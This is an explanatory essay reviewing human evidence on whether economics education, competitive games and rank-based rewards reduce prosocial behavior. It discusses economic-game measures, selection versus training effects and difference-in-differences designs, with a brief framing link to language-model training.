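# Does competitive training make people less prosocial? The human evidence and what it implies for language models

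## What the question means and how prosocial behavior is measured

People have long suspected that practice at pursuing one's own gain or beating others makes a person less kind and cooperative in general. Researchers have tested this on economics students, players of violent and competitive video games, and people whose rewards depend on rank. Developers of language models face a similar question, because they train models on tasks with scores and winners and then use them for many other tasks. The human studies are the older evidence on this question.

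There is little dispute that people are less prosocial toward rivals during a contest. Kosse, Rajan and Tincani (2023), in *The Persistent Effect of Competition on Prosociality*, review theory and experiments in which contestants help their rivals less and sometimes cheat or sabotage them. The open question is whether the effect lasts after the contest and extends to people who are not rivals. A *spillover* is an effect of one setting on behavior in another where the first setting's rules and rewards no longer apply. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. The strong form of the worry is that competition changes dispositions, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer them from choices in games, questionnaire answers or charitable donations.

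*Prosocial behavior* means action that benefits others at some cost to oneself, such as giving, cooperating, helping or returning trust. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, define it in nearly the same way, but treat the cost as usual rather than necessary. Psychologists often don't define the term. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, found a definition in only 70 of 273 articles on the subject in four journals. Some of those definitions are based on intention, some on result and some on social approval. Flattering a boss to win a promotion can count as prosocial by both intention and result, since the flatterer means to please the boss and does. Pfattheicher and colleagues advise against assuming that a finding about one form of prosocial behavior, such as charity donations, holds for another. For example, a tournament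 might teach people to stop doing favors for colleagues without changing how much they donate.

### Three kinds of competitive training

The phrase "competitive training" covers experiences that have less in common than it suggests.

Standard economics starts from *homo economicus*, a rational agent who serves his own interest. Students in an economics course learn this model without having to compete with one another, and they may take it as a forecast of how others will act, or as advice. Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2023), in *University students, economics education, and self-interest*, trace the debate over economics education to the fear that students who study this agent come to resemble him. Economists have done much of the research on this question, often on their own students.

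Games and sport are different because the practice consists of repeatedly defeating an opponent. Psychologists have studied this mostly through video games, where violence and competition often occur together and are hard to separate.

The remaining kind is rewards that depend on rank, such as a bonus for the best salesperson, a promotion only one colleague can get, or a university place for the top of the class. Labor and education economists study these. Kosse and colleagues studied a Chilean policy that offers university admission to the top 15 percent of students in each participating high school. Under the ordinary system, a student needs a good score on a national exam, and a schoolmate's score hardly matters. Under the policy, a student can lose a guaranteed place because a schoolmate gets better grades. The ordinary system is also competitive, since the exam ranks students nationwide,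 so the study compares more competition among schoolmates with less.

Thielmann and colleagues distinguish *greed*, the wish to get as much as possible for oneself, from *competitiveness*, the wish to get more than the other person, and *spite*, the wish that the other person get little. Economics lessons are about greed, while tournaments reward competitiveness. A person could pick up one motive without the other, so we can infer little about chess players or sales teams from a finding about economics students alone.

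### Five explanations of a difference

If a group with competitive training is less generous than a group without it, there are at least five possible explanations.

If people with competitive training behave less prosocially than people without it, the difference may be a *selection effect*, meaning that it existed before the training because different kinds of people chose the training. Frank, Gilovich and Regan raise this possibility about their own comparisons in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, since people who pick economics may have been more self-interested to begin with. The difference may also be a *training effect*, a change caused by the training itself, which is called indoctrination in the debate over economics students.

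A drop in prosocial behavior may also be a short-lived reaction to the situation. Kosse and colleagues describe two well-known processes that could determine whether it lasts. In habit formation, people who repeatedly withhold help come to do so automatically, even after the reason has gone. In habituation, a stimulus loses its effect if it continues for long enough. Laboratory contests usually end within an hour, so they cannot show which process dominates in a contest that lasts for years.

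Training could also make people cooperate less without making them care less about others, by leading them to expect that others will not cooperate. Frank and colleagues tried to isolate this effect by asking students what they would do if they knew for certain that their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics course, 18 said they would take advantage of the partner, compared with 14 of 41 students from other fields. Nearly everyone in both groups said they would not cooperate with a partner who was sure to defect. Expectations therefore matter a great deal, but the groups still differed when expectations were held fixed. The answers were hypothetical, and they cannot show whether the economics courses caused the difference.

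Finally, the measure may be faulty. Participants may misread a game, or treat it as a test with a correct answer that economics students happen to know. Nielsen and colleagues (abstract on ScienceGate's *economic games* page) note that participants in some experiments give money to a computer, which concern for the recipient can hardly explain. But people who score high on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait, also give more, which is hard to attribute to confusion.

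These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | When the gap appears | Whether it lasts | Behavior toward strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | Before the training starts | Yes, at about its starting size | Less prosocial, as it was before the training |
| Training effect | During the training, and more with more of it | Yes, after the training ends | Less prosocial, if a disposition has changed |
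| Short-lived reaction | During the contest or minutes after | No | Little change, or a change that soon fades |
| Changed expectations | Once beliefs about others have shifted | As long as the beliefs do | Less prosocial mainly where the outcome depends on what the stranger does |
| Faulty measure | Whenever researchers use that measure | Only on that measure | No difference on better measures |

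Several of these explanations can be true together. Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues describe one study whose results suggested that selection explained students' preferences and indoctrination explained their beliefs about other people. Changed expectations are strictly an effect of training when training caused them, but they have their own row because the remedy differs. Experience with cooperative people can correct someone who has become too pessimistic about others, but it would do less for someone who has stopped caring.

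A study's design determines which explanations it can tell apart. Comparing trained and untrained people at one point in time cannot separate selection from training. Measuring the same people before and after training helps, because the change in the trained group minus the change in a comparison group (the *difference-in-differences*) excludes any fixed gap between the groups. Random assignment removes selection, as long as similar people drop out of both groups.

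### The five games

Economists usually measure prosocial behavior with short games that anonymous people play for real money. The reason, according to Thielmann and colleagues, is that anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but looking generous in a paid game requires giving up money. The typical results below also come from their review.

In the *dictator game*, one person divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything. In experiments, dictators give away about 30 percent on average. Roughly a third give nothing, a third give some but less than half, and a third give half or more.

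The *ultimatum game* is like the dictator game, except that the recipient can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Proposers offer about 40 percent, which is more than dictators give, probably because they want to avoid a refusal. Recipients nearly always refuse offers below 10 percent and hardly ever refuse offers of 40 percent or more.

In the *trust game*, a first player decides how much of a sum to send to a second player. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. First players typically send half, and second players return about 37 percent of what they receive. For example, a first player with 10 tokens sends 5, and the second player receives 15 and returns about 5.5. The first player therefore roughly breaks even.

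In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the payoffs that Thielmann and colleagues use, both get 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (7 against 5, or 3 against 1), yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. About 47 percent of players cooperate, but the rate ranges from 5 to 97 percent across studies, so comparing rates between experiments requires care.

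The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Each member keeps money or puts it in a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Take four players with 10 tokens each and a pot that the experimenter doubles. A player who gives *g* tokens ends with

10 − *g* + (2 × total in the pot) / 4.

In a four-player public goods game, each player starts with 10 tokens and decides how many to put in a pot, which is doubled and split equally. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 20. If nobody gives, each stays at 10. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, he ends with 25 and they end with 15 each. Whatever the others do, each token a player gives returns half a token to him and half to each of the other three, so he loses 0.5 and the rest of the group gains 1.5. Economists call the half that returns to the giver the marginal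 per capita return, and contributions tend to rise when it is higher. On average, players contribute about 40 percent of their tokens.

A low contribution in a public goods game can reflect little concern for others or an expectation that others won't contribute. The arithmetic above is the same whatever the others do, but many people will cooperate only with cooperators. The same ambiguity affects choices in the prisoner's dilemma and the first player's choice in the trust game. In the dictator game the recipient can do nothing, so a drop in giving points more directly to reduced concern for others than a drop in public goods contributions does. Some variants of these games separate these two motives. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, either player can withdraw, and both then receive a fixed sum. Someone who defects in the ordinary game but withdraws when given the chance was probably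 afraid of being exploited rather than keen to exploit.

A dictator who gives nothing may be greedy, competitive or spiteful, and the ordinary game cannot show which. In a variant called the *generosity game*, the dictator's own payment is fixed, and the only decision is how much the other person gets. Greed is no reason to hold back there, so holding back suggests competitiveness or spite. If tournaments make people more competitive in particular, the effect should appear in the generosity game.

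Thielmann and colleagues also note that a person's behavior in one game correlates far from perfectly with their behavior in others. Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of economics students, in which researchers measured "self-interest" with five games and three questionnaires. The researchers variously used the ultimatum game to measure self-interest, greed and prosocial behavior.

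### Surveys, donations and general prosociality

Large studies often use survey items instead, which avoids having to run a game in, for example, 128 schools. Kosse and colleagues asked students how far they agreed that "people have only the best intentions" (trust), whether they return favors (reciprocity), and how willing they were to help others without expecting anything back (altruism). Students answered on an 11-point scale, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. The items come from a set that its designers chose because the answers best predicted behavior in paid experiments. But they still record what people think of themselves, and the trust item is explicitly about expectations. At a later follow-up, the researchers added versions about former schoolmates, which let them compare attitudes toward old rivals with attitudes toward people in general and so test for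 a spillover.

Field measures record what people do when they do not think they are in an experiment, for example whether they give to a collector, volunteer or help a stranger. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested whether the games predict this behavior. The same participants played the games, later met real requests for help or money, and reported their past good deeds. According to the university's summary, LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, the requests included carrying boxes and giving to charity, and one of the games was the four-player public goods game above, in pounds. Of 40 correlations between game and field behavior, one was statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about two. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also pooled the earlier literature and found an average correlation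 of 0.14, which means that behavior in the game accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in behavior outside it. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, cite this figure as a reason for their own experiments.

That is damning for a single game compared with a single good deed, but two further results soften it. *Bridging the gap* paid participants €15 in small notes and coins, had them walk past a charity collector on the way out, and compared their donations with their choices in several versions of the dictator game days earlier. The more a version resembled the real encounter (a recipient in need, money the player had earned, a face-to-face request), the better it predicted donations, but it did not get better at predicting who would click on a link about volunteering. Much prosocial behavior therefore depends on the situation.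 *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), by the same two researchers, followed people's daily good deeds for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Averaging over more deeds and more rounds made the games much better predictors. There does seem to be a general prosocial disposition, but one round of one game measures it poorly.

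A single dictator game played after a contest is weak evidence of how competitive training affects people's character, whether they give less or the same amount.

Treatment effects can also differ between the laboratory and the field. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) cites a review by Mitchell of 217 comparisons of the two. Effects changed sign more often in social psychology than in any other subfield, while results from industrial and organizational psychology carried over most reliably.

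### Effect sizes, pooled studies and missing studies

Games are scored in tokens and surveys in points, so researchers convert differences into a common unit. The *standardized effect*, or *d*, is the average of one group minus the average of the other, divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread. At the end of the two-year contest in Chile, Kosse and colleagues found prosociality scores about 0.12 SD lower in the schools with the rank-based policy, roughly the size of the gap between boys and girls in the same data. If scores follow a bell curve, about 55 percent of the students under the policy would score below the average of the others, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. That difference would be too small to notice in a single classmate. Noise in the measure shrinks *d* because it widens the spread. If half the variation in a one-shot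 choice is noise, a true effect of 0.20 shows up as about 0.14.

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and estimates how much the true effect varies between them. Pooling makes up for small samples but doesn't correct a flaw that all the studies share. If thirty studies all compare students who chose economics with students who did not, pooling them gives a precise estimate of the combined effect of the students' self-selection and their training.

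*Publication bias* arises when studies with a clear result get published and studies without one don't, which makes the average published effect too large. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez reported all 40 of their correlations, but a paper on only the one significant correlation would have suggested that the games predict real behavior. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) argue that the field is prone to this bias because no rule fixes which real behavior a game should match, so a researcher can dismiss a failed comparison as irrelevant and explain a successful one after the fact. Researchers guard against publication bias by publishing their hypotheses and outcome measures before they collect data, and by looking for unpublished studies when they pool results. They can also check whether small studies report bigger effects than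 large ones, a common sign that small studies without clear results are missing.

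## Comparisons of economics students with other students

Most research on economics students compares them with other students at one point in time. Both groups play the same game or fill in the same questionnaire, and the researchers compare their average results.

In public goods games that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames ran in 1981, first-semester graduate students in economics put 20 percent of their money in the common pot, while the other participants put in 49 percent on average. Frank and colleagues, who recount the experiment, report that when Marwell and Ames asked what a fair contribution was, three quarters of the non-economists said half or more. More than a third of the economists refused to answer or gave an answer too complicated to classify. Those who did answer were much more likely than the non-economists to say that contributing little or nothing was fair.

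The comparison group was a poor match, though. The non-economists were high school students and undergraduates, half of them women, while graduate classes in economics were mostly male. Men cooperate less in these games, so the difference in sex may explain part of the gap. Gerlach (2017) notes in *The games economists play* that one attempt to repeat the result failed, but also lists a dozen later studies in which economics students behaved more selfishly, in games including the ultimatum game and the trust game.

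### Cooperation and generosity in paid games

John Carter and Michael Irons (1991) had 92 students play the ultimatum game for $10. According to the figures Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues extracted, economics students kept about $0.71 more than other students as proposers and were willing to accept about $0.74 less as responders. Carter and Irons gave the proposer's role to whoever scored higher on a word game. As Frank and colleagues point out, economics students learn that pay should follow productivity, so they may have felt they had earned the larger share.

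Carter and Irons also compared first-year students with seniors. If economics courses make people selfish, the gap between economics students and others should be larger among seniors. It was not, and Frey and Meier (2003) quote their conclusion that "economists are born, not made." But the study had only 92 participants, or about a dozen in each group when divided by subject, role and year, so it could easily have missed a real effect of the courses.

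Frank and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the prisoner's dilemma. Students met in groups of three, talked, and then went to separate rooms to choose whether to cooperate with or defect on each of the other two. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Each student received a single payment that combined the earnings from both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. Across 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4 percent of the time and other students 38.8 percent. Men were 24 percentage points more likely to defect than women, but after the researchers controlled for sex, year of study and the version of the game, economics majors were still 17 points more likely to defect.

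The experiment had three versions. In one, students could promise each other during the conversation that they would cooperate, although nobody could enforce a promise or find out who had broken it. The gap almost disappeared in that version, where economics majors defected 28.6 percent of the time and others 25.9 percent. In the two versions without promises, the rates were 71.8 and 47.3 percent. This doesn't fit well with the idea that economics majors just care less about other people, because someone who doesn't care about a partner has no reason to keep an unenforceable promise. Economics majors may instead interpret the game differently when nobody has promised anything. When the students explained their choices, 31 percent of the economics students mentioned only features of the game itself, compared with 17 percent of the others, who more often mentioned human nature or their feelings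 about the partner.

### Charity, lost letters and bribes

Economics students study games, so a gap that appears only in games would be of limited interest. Frank and colleagues also mailed questionnaires about charitable giving to 1,245 college professors in 23 disciplines and got 576 usable replies. Of the 75 economists, 9.3 percent (seven people) said they gave nothing to charity, compared with between 1.1 and 4.2 percent in the other groups of disciplines. At the natural scientists' rate, two or three economists would have said this, so the difference depends on four or five professors. On average, economists gave 91 percent of what the researchers would have expected given the economists' estimated incomes. Economists also reported slightly more volunteer hours than the average professor.

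Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen distrusted both games and questionnaires, so for *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996) they left 64 envelopes in classrooms, one per class, shortly before the students came in. Each envelope was unsealed, stamped and addressed, and held ten $1 bills and a note saying that the money repaid a loan. Half went to upper-level economics classes and half to upper-level classes in other subjects, mainly psychology, political science and history. Of the 32 envelopes left in economics classes, 18 came back with the money (56 percent), compared with 10 of the 32 left elsewhere (31 percent). Another envelope from a non-economics class came back empty, with a false return address for a "Mr. IOU."

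That is the opposite of what the games would suggest. Yezer and colleagues concluded that economics students are substantially more cooperative in real life than other students, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and if four fewer economics letters had come back, the count would have been 14 to 10. Nobody knows who picked up the letters. Some may have lain there until the next class, which would usually have been in another subject, though such mix-ups would shrink a real difference rather than create one. Yezer and colleagues also acknowledge that students in advanced economics courses may be more studious and better behaved to begin with.

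They also suggest that economics students may be more candid. When asked how likely they were to return an envelope containing $100, economics students and others in introductory courses both gave an average answer of about 68 percent. If students would return the envelope as often as they returned the letters in the experiment, economics students overstated their honesty by 12 percentage points and the others by 37. Surveys would then make economics students look worse relative to other students than they are. This is speculative, since the students surveyed were not the ones who found the letters, and $100 is a bigger temptation than $10.

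In their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) conceded that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. They rested their case on the claims that economics training encourages the view that people are mainly self-interested, that people who hold this view expect others to defect, and that people who expect a partner to defect nearly always defect themselves. They concluded that the burden of proof lay with anyone who denied that economics training inhibits cooperation. Frey and Meier, who studied donation records at the University of Zurich, thought that this side had convinced most academics, even though the literature was much less uniform.

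Even if every link in that chain holds, it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Frank and colleagues began with. Expecting little of others is a reason to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but not to keep a stranger's $10. So both sides could be right if economics students are less cooperative in social dilemmas but just as likely as anyone else to return a letter.

Björn Frank and Günther Schulze (2000) tested a different kind of honesty with a bribery experiment on 161 students. They chose corruption because it conflicts with generally accepted moral norms, so a corrupt choice is harder to explain as a clever move in a game. As with the letters, dishonesty paid, but here the economics students were more corrupt than the others, after controlling for sex and other factors. The two samples were small and came from different universities, so neither result deserves much weight.

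### What economics students expect of others

Gerlach investigated why economics students make more selfish choices and distinguished three possible explanations. The students may care less about fairness when they divide money. They may care as much as other students but have a different idea of what is fair. Or they may agree with other students about what is fair but expect others to act unfairly, and so feel less obliged to be fair themselves.

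In Gerlach's experiment, 165 students at a British university played a game with three roles. A proposer gets £12 and offers any part of it to a receiver. A judge, who has £7, can let the offer stand or pay £2 to cancel it and divide the £12 differently. A purely selfish judge never pays, and a purely selfish proposer who knows this offers nothing. Each student played all three roles. They first said, as receivers, how much they expected to get. Then they made an offer, explained it in a few sentences, and judged someone else's offer. Gerlach asked what a fair offer would have been only at the end, so that the question would not influence the choices.

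| | Economics (42 students) | Arts (60) | Sciences (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of £12 | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Mentioned fairness when explaining the offer | 48% | 67% | 59% |
| Called this amount fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Expected to be offered | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Canceled an offer they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

The groups agreed almost exactly on what was fair, which counts against the second explanation. They differed most clearly in what they offered and what they expected from others. Gerlach estimated that lower expectations accounted for about 53 percent of the difference in offers, and concluded that economics students behave more selfishly largely because they expect others to.

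Differences in expectations may not be the whole explanation. Economics students mentioned fairness less often than either other group, and although the difference was not statistically significant, 42 students are too few to rule out a real one. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a student who has already decided to give £3 may assume that most people would do the same. Gerlach asked about expectations first to guard against this, but admits that a student can decide as soon as he reads the instructions. Expectations alone also don't explain why arts students offered 54p more than they expected to receive and science students 81p more, while economics students offered almost exactly what they expected.

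The judges' decisions are even harder to attribute to expectations, because the judge has already seen the offer. Gerlach argues that people who think nobody follows a rule see less point in enforcing it. That is possible, but an unwillingness to spend £2 on a stranger would produce the same result. In the hypothetical questions that Frank and colleagues asked, a gap between economics students and other students also remained when students were sure that their partner would cooperate. Pessimism about others probably explains a good part of the difference in games, but not all of it.

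### How consistent the gap is

Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues tried to assess the whole literature. Of the 28 results in their table of conclusions, 21 showed economics or business students to be more self-interested on at least some measure, five showed no significant difference, and two showed economics students to be as cooperative as others or more so. In the text they put the share with a difference at 62 percent and then at 86 percent, but neither figure matches the table. The classification is also debatable. Gerlach cites a 1998 experiment by Selten and Ockenfels as a case of economics students giving less, while Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues list it as showing no significant difference.

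The quality of the evidence is a bigger concern than the count. Of the 29 studies, 24 measured participants only once, with an average sample of 216. Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues judged 21 to be at high risk of selection bias. Their search terms included words like "self-interest" and "selfish," which may have favored papers reporting selfishness. Their review doesn't include Marwell and Ames's experiment or the lost-letter study.

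The most recent large comparison, *Side Effects May Include Selfishness?* (Dzionek-Kozłowska, Malaczewska and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It reports a survey of 530 second-year students in seven programs at a Polish university. The students read about six situations, such as finding a wallet with cash, riding public transport without a ticket, and taking office supplies home. For each, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely a stranger was to act honestly and how likely they themselves were. The 100 economics students had just completed 140 hours of standard introductory economics, while the students of biology, journalism and mathematics had taken none.

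Economics students gave the highest or second-highest estimates of honesty on eight of the twelve questions. The programs differed significantly on five questions, and law and journalism students usually gave some of the lowest estimates. Students who had taken more hours of economics tended to give higher estimates on every question, but the correlations were tiny (0.02 to 0.16) and only three were significant.

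A survey about imaginary situations can't refute the idea that economics education does moral harm, although the paper's subtitle presents it as a refutation. On average, students gave themselves an 86 percent chance of returning the wallet and strangers a 50 percent chance. When other researchers left thousands of real wallets in 40 countries, people in Poland returned 70 to 76 percent of them. So the students overestimated their own chance of returning the wallet and underestimated other people's. The estimates for strangers are more informative, because they bear directly on the idea that economics makes people cynical. Economics students thought a stranger had a 51 percent chance of returning the wallet, about the same as the average for all programs. If they expect less of other people in Gerlach's game but not in everyday life, they may have learned a view about how people play games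 for money.

The result of the Polish survey also depends on the comparison group. Economics students look honest next to journalism students but would look less honest next to mathematics students on some questions. Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues describe a similar problem in a series of experiments that began with Ariel Rubinstein (2006). He asked students to imagine running a company and choose how many workers to lay off, and economics students chose the most profitable option more often than students of other subjects. When Cipriani and colleagues repeated the study in 2009, law students chose it even more often than economics students did. When the researchers presented the same trade-off as a formula instead of a table, students of every subject moved toward maximizing profit, and the differences between subjects largely disappeared. Economics students may be quicker to treat a question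 about people as an exercise with a right answer, but other students do the same when the question looks enough like an exercise.

### Gaps that widen with years of study

Frank and colleagues also checked whether the gap grows with years of study, using the versions of their prisoner's dilemma without promises. Among students of other subjects, the defection rate was 53.7 percent in the first two years of college and 40.2 percent in the last two. Among economics majors, the rates were 73.7 and 70.0 percent, so the gap was 20 points among younger students and about 30 points among older ones. Frank and colleagues took this as consistent with a training effect, in which economics cancels out a tendency to become more cooperative with age. They considered this evidence, along with a survey of students' honesty at the start and end of a course, weaker than their evidence that a gap exists.

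*Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, using data collected in Berlin in 2010 from 218 business and social work students. The students were either in the first week of their studies or had completed at least five terms. Social work attracts people who want to help others, so the contrast with business is stark. Everyone played six variants of the dictator game. In the basic version, players had €10 to divide. After adjustment for age and sex, first-term business students gave about €1.07 less than first-term social work students, and final-term business students gave €1.77 less. Final-term social work students gave about the same as first-term ones, who were already close to an even split and so may have had little room to become more generous.

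In another variant, another player has €15, keeps €10 and passes €5 to the participant, who decides how much of the €5 to pass on to a third person. First-term business students behaved almost like social work students. Final-term business students passed on about 15 percentage points less. Petersen and colleagues interpret this as a willingness to follow a selfish example. They conclude that selection and training contribute about equally to the gap between final-term business students and first-term social work students.

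The estimates are less certain than they look. Petersen and colleagues calculated their standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary by chance, across a handful of recruitment groups. This method usually understates uncertainty with so few groups. In the basic game, they report an implausibly small standard error of 0.6 percentage points for a comparison of 60 students with 47.

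The final-term group includes only students who stayed, while the first-term group also includes students who may later drop out. A larger sample would not solve this problem. Gerlach notes that in any study that compares students in different years, a gap that grows with study can come from learning, from less selfish students dropping out, or from something else, such as age.

A made-up example shows how much dropout can affect these comparisons. Suppose every student is either a sharer, who always gives €5 out of €10 in the dictator game, or a keeper, who always gives nothing, and nobody ever changes type. Economics starts with 500 sharers and 500 keepers, and another subject starts with 700 sharers and 300 keepers, because sharers find economics less appealing. Each year, 30 percent of the sharers and 10 percent of the keepers leave economics, perhaps because the sharers enjoy it less.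 In the other subject, 20 percent of both types leave.

| Year | Sharers left in economics | Keepers left in economics | Average gift, economics | Average gift, other subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | €2.50 | €3.50 | €1.00 |
| 2 | 350 | 450 | €2.19 | €3.50 | €1.31 |
| 3 | 245 | 405 | €1.88 | €3.50 | €1.62 |

A researcher who tests all three years at once finds that economics students start out less generous and that the gap grows by €0.62. Training has no effect in this example, but the researcher would naturally attribute €1.00 of the third-year gap to selection and €0.62 to training. Subtracting the change in the other subject doesn't help, because the average there stays at €3.50. The overall dropout rates don't reveal the error either, because they are similar, with 650 students remaining in economics and 640 in the other subject.

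Dropout does not necessarily explain the Berlin result, even though the numbers in the example resemble it. A gap this large requires sharers to leave economics at three times the rate of keepers. If 20 percent of sharers left each year instead of 30 percent, the gap in the third year would be only €1.29. Students leave economics for many reasons that have no obvious connection with generosity, such as failing mathematics.

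Petersen and colleagues also gave the students questionnaires about broad values, such as concern for the welfare of all people, and found no significant difference between first-term and final-term students in the same field. They argue that this is evidence against dropout, because if generous students had been leaving, the values of those who remained should have shifted too. The finding also counts against the idea that business courses change a person's general disposition, because such a change should show up in broad values. It fits better with a change in how students approach games about money. But with 114 business students, the study could have missed a modest shift in values.

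In the example, a researcher could find the true training effect by testing the same students twice. The 650 students who reach the third year also gave €1.88 on average in their first year, so the effect measured on them is zero.

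## Studies that follow economics students over time

Testing the same students twice solves the dropout problem, but it doesn't show what caused a change. Whatever they study, students get older at university, run short of money and learn to ignore requests for donations. If economics students give less in their third year than in their first, the cause could be economics or three years of student life. Researchers therefore follow students of other subjects over the same period and subtract their change from the economics students' change.

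### Difference-in-differences

The calculation is:

training effect = (trained group after − trained group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose 70 percent of economics students give to a student charity when they arrive, and 62 percent do so two years later. Among students of other subjects, the share falls from 76 to 70 percent. Then

(62 − 70) − (70 − 76) = −8 − (−6) = −2

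and the estimated training effect is minus 2 percentage points. Someone who looked only at economics students would have blamed economics for a fall of 8 points. Someone who compared the two groups only at the end would also have found 8 points (62 against 70), although 6 of them were there on arrival.

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, write the same calculation as a regression:

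yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γ Postₜ + β (Econᵢ × Postₜ) + uᵢₜ

Here y is the behavior of student i at time t. The term α is a separate baseline for each student, called a *fixed effect*, which accounts for everything about the student that stays the same, such as upbringing or the reasons for choosing economics. Post is 0 at the first measurement and 1 at the second, so γ is the change in the comparison group. Econ is 1 for economics students and 0 for others, so β is the extra change among economics students. The term u is the variation that the other terms don't explain. In the example, γ is −6 and β is −2.

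The subtraction gives the right answer only if the economics students would have changed as much as the others did if they hadn't studied economics. This is the *parallel-trends assumption*. In the example, it means that 64 percent of them would still have been giving after two years of some other subject, a figure nobody can observe.

The assumption can fail because the groups were already changing in different ways. A student who is losing interest in good causes and becoming more interested in a finance career may choose economics for that reason, and would have stopped giving anyway. The comparison subject may also change people. If social work students are becoming more generous, economics students will look worse beside them even if studying economics has no effect, because the method only estimates the effect of one subject relative to another.

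When the groups start at different levels, a small estimated effect can double or halve depending on how the change is measured. The share of other students who gave fell from 76 to 70 percent, a drop of 6 points, or 7.9 percent of the starting share. If economics students would also have fallen by 6 points without the training, the training effect is −2 points. If they would have had the same proportional fall, from 70 to 64.5 percent, the effect is −2.5 points. If their odds of giving would have fallen by the same proportion as the other students' odds, the effect is −1.2 points.

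Researchers can make the assumption more credible by measuring students several times before the training starts. If both groups changed in similar ways over that period, they would probably have continued to do so without the training. This is difficult with economics students because their training often begins in their first week at university.

### An honesty survey at the start and end of a term

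Frank and colleagues surveyed students in two introductory microeconomics classes and one introductory astronomy class at Cornell University, in the first week of term in September and again in the last week of term in December. The students considered two situations. In one, the owner of a small business receives ten computers but is billed for only nine. In the other, someone finds a lost envelope containing $100 and the owner's address. For each, students estimated how likely another person was to do the honest thing, and how likely they were to do it themselves.

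Of the two economics instructors, Instructor A did research on game theory and heavily emphasized the prisoner's dilemma and how the need to survive often works against cooperation. Instructor B, a specialist in economic development in Maoist China, used a mainstream textbook but gave these topics less weight. Frank and colleagues expected a larger effect in A's class and found one. The share of students whose answers became less honest between September and December was largest in A's class, smaller in B's, and smallest in the astronomy class. In September the two economics classes had given almost identical answers.

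The comparison of A with B is the most persuasive part of the design, because both groups had chosen economics and started from the same place. But with only one class of each kind, anything else unusual about A's class would look like an effect of teaching the prisoner's dilemma. The scoring is also crude. Frank and colleagues recorded only whether each answer became more honest, became less honest or stayed the same, and compared the shares of less honest answers. If 40 percent of a class moved down and 40 percent moved up by the same amount, the class would look worse than one in which 20 percent moved down and nobody moved up, even though its average had not changed.

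Half of the questions were about other people, so part of the shift may be pessimism about strangers. The students' answers about themselves were hypothetical. Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues based two of the situations in their Polish survey on these questions, but they asked only once, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had changed.

### Donations at the University of Zurich

In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, Frey and Meier studied whether students at the University of Zurich chose to make small donations. Students had to renew their registration every semester, and the form let them tick a box for each of two donations. One was 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) for a fund that made cheap loans to needy students, and the other was 5 francs (about $3) for a fund that supported foreign students. The data cover 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters,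 from the winter of 1998/99 to the winter of 2000/01.

Frey and Meier found that students of economics and business gave to at least one fund 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for other students. New students made their first choice before attending any lectures, so the gap between the two groups at that point, 68.0 versus 72.8 percent, is a selection effect. Students from high schools that specialized in economics also gave less, which could be due to selection or to training at school, but the results were the same when Frey and Meier excluded them.

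The later years are harder to interpret. After about two years, Zurich students took an exam, and those who passed entered the main stage of their degree. Giving rose slightly among other students at that stage, but economics and business students were 6.9 percentage points less likely to give than that rise would predict. Training could explain the gap, but many students fail the exam, and those who pass may have been less generous from the start. Doctoral students in economics and business, who had the most training, also gave more than would be expected if training reduced giving.

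Frey and Meier dealt with this by giving each student a separate baseline. They used a version of the method for yes-or-no choices, which includes only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. The other three quarters made the same choice every time or decided only once. Each additional semester of economics lowered the odds of giving by about 2 percent more than a semester of another subject did, a difference well within the range of chance. The estimates for entering the main stage and for starting a doctorate were not significant either, and both were in the direction of more giving. Frey and Meier concluded that economics education does not make people less willing to give.

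For a student with a 70 percent chance of giving, the estimate amounts to a fall of about 2 percentage points after four semesters of economics, with a margin of error from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. The data are therefore consistent with a modest training effect but don't establish one.

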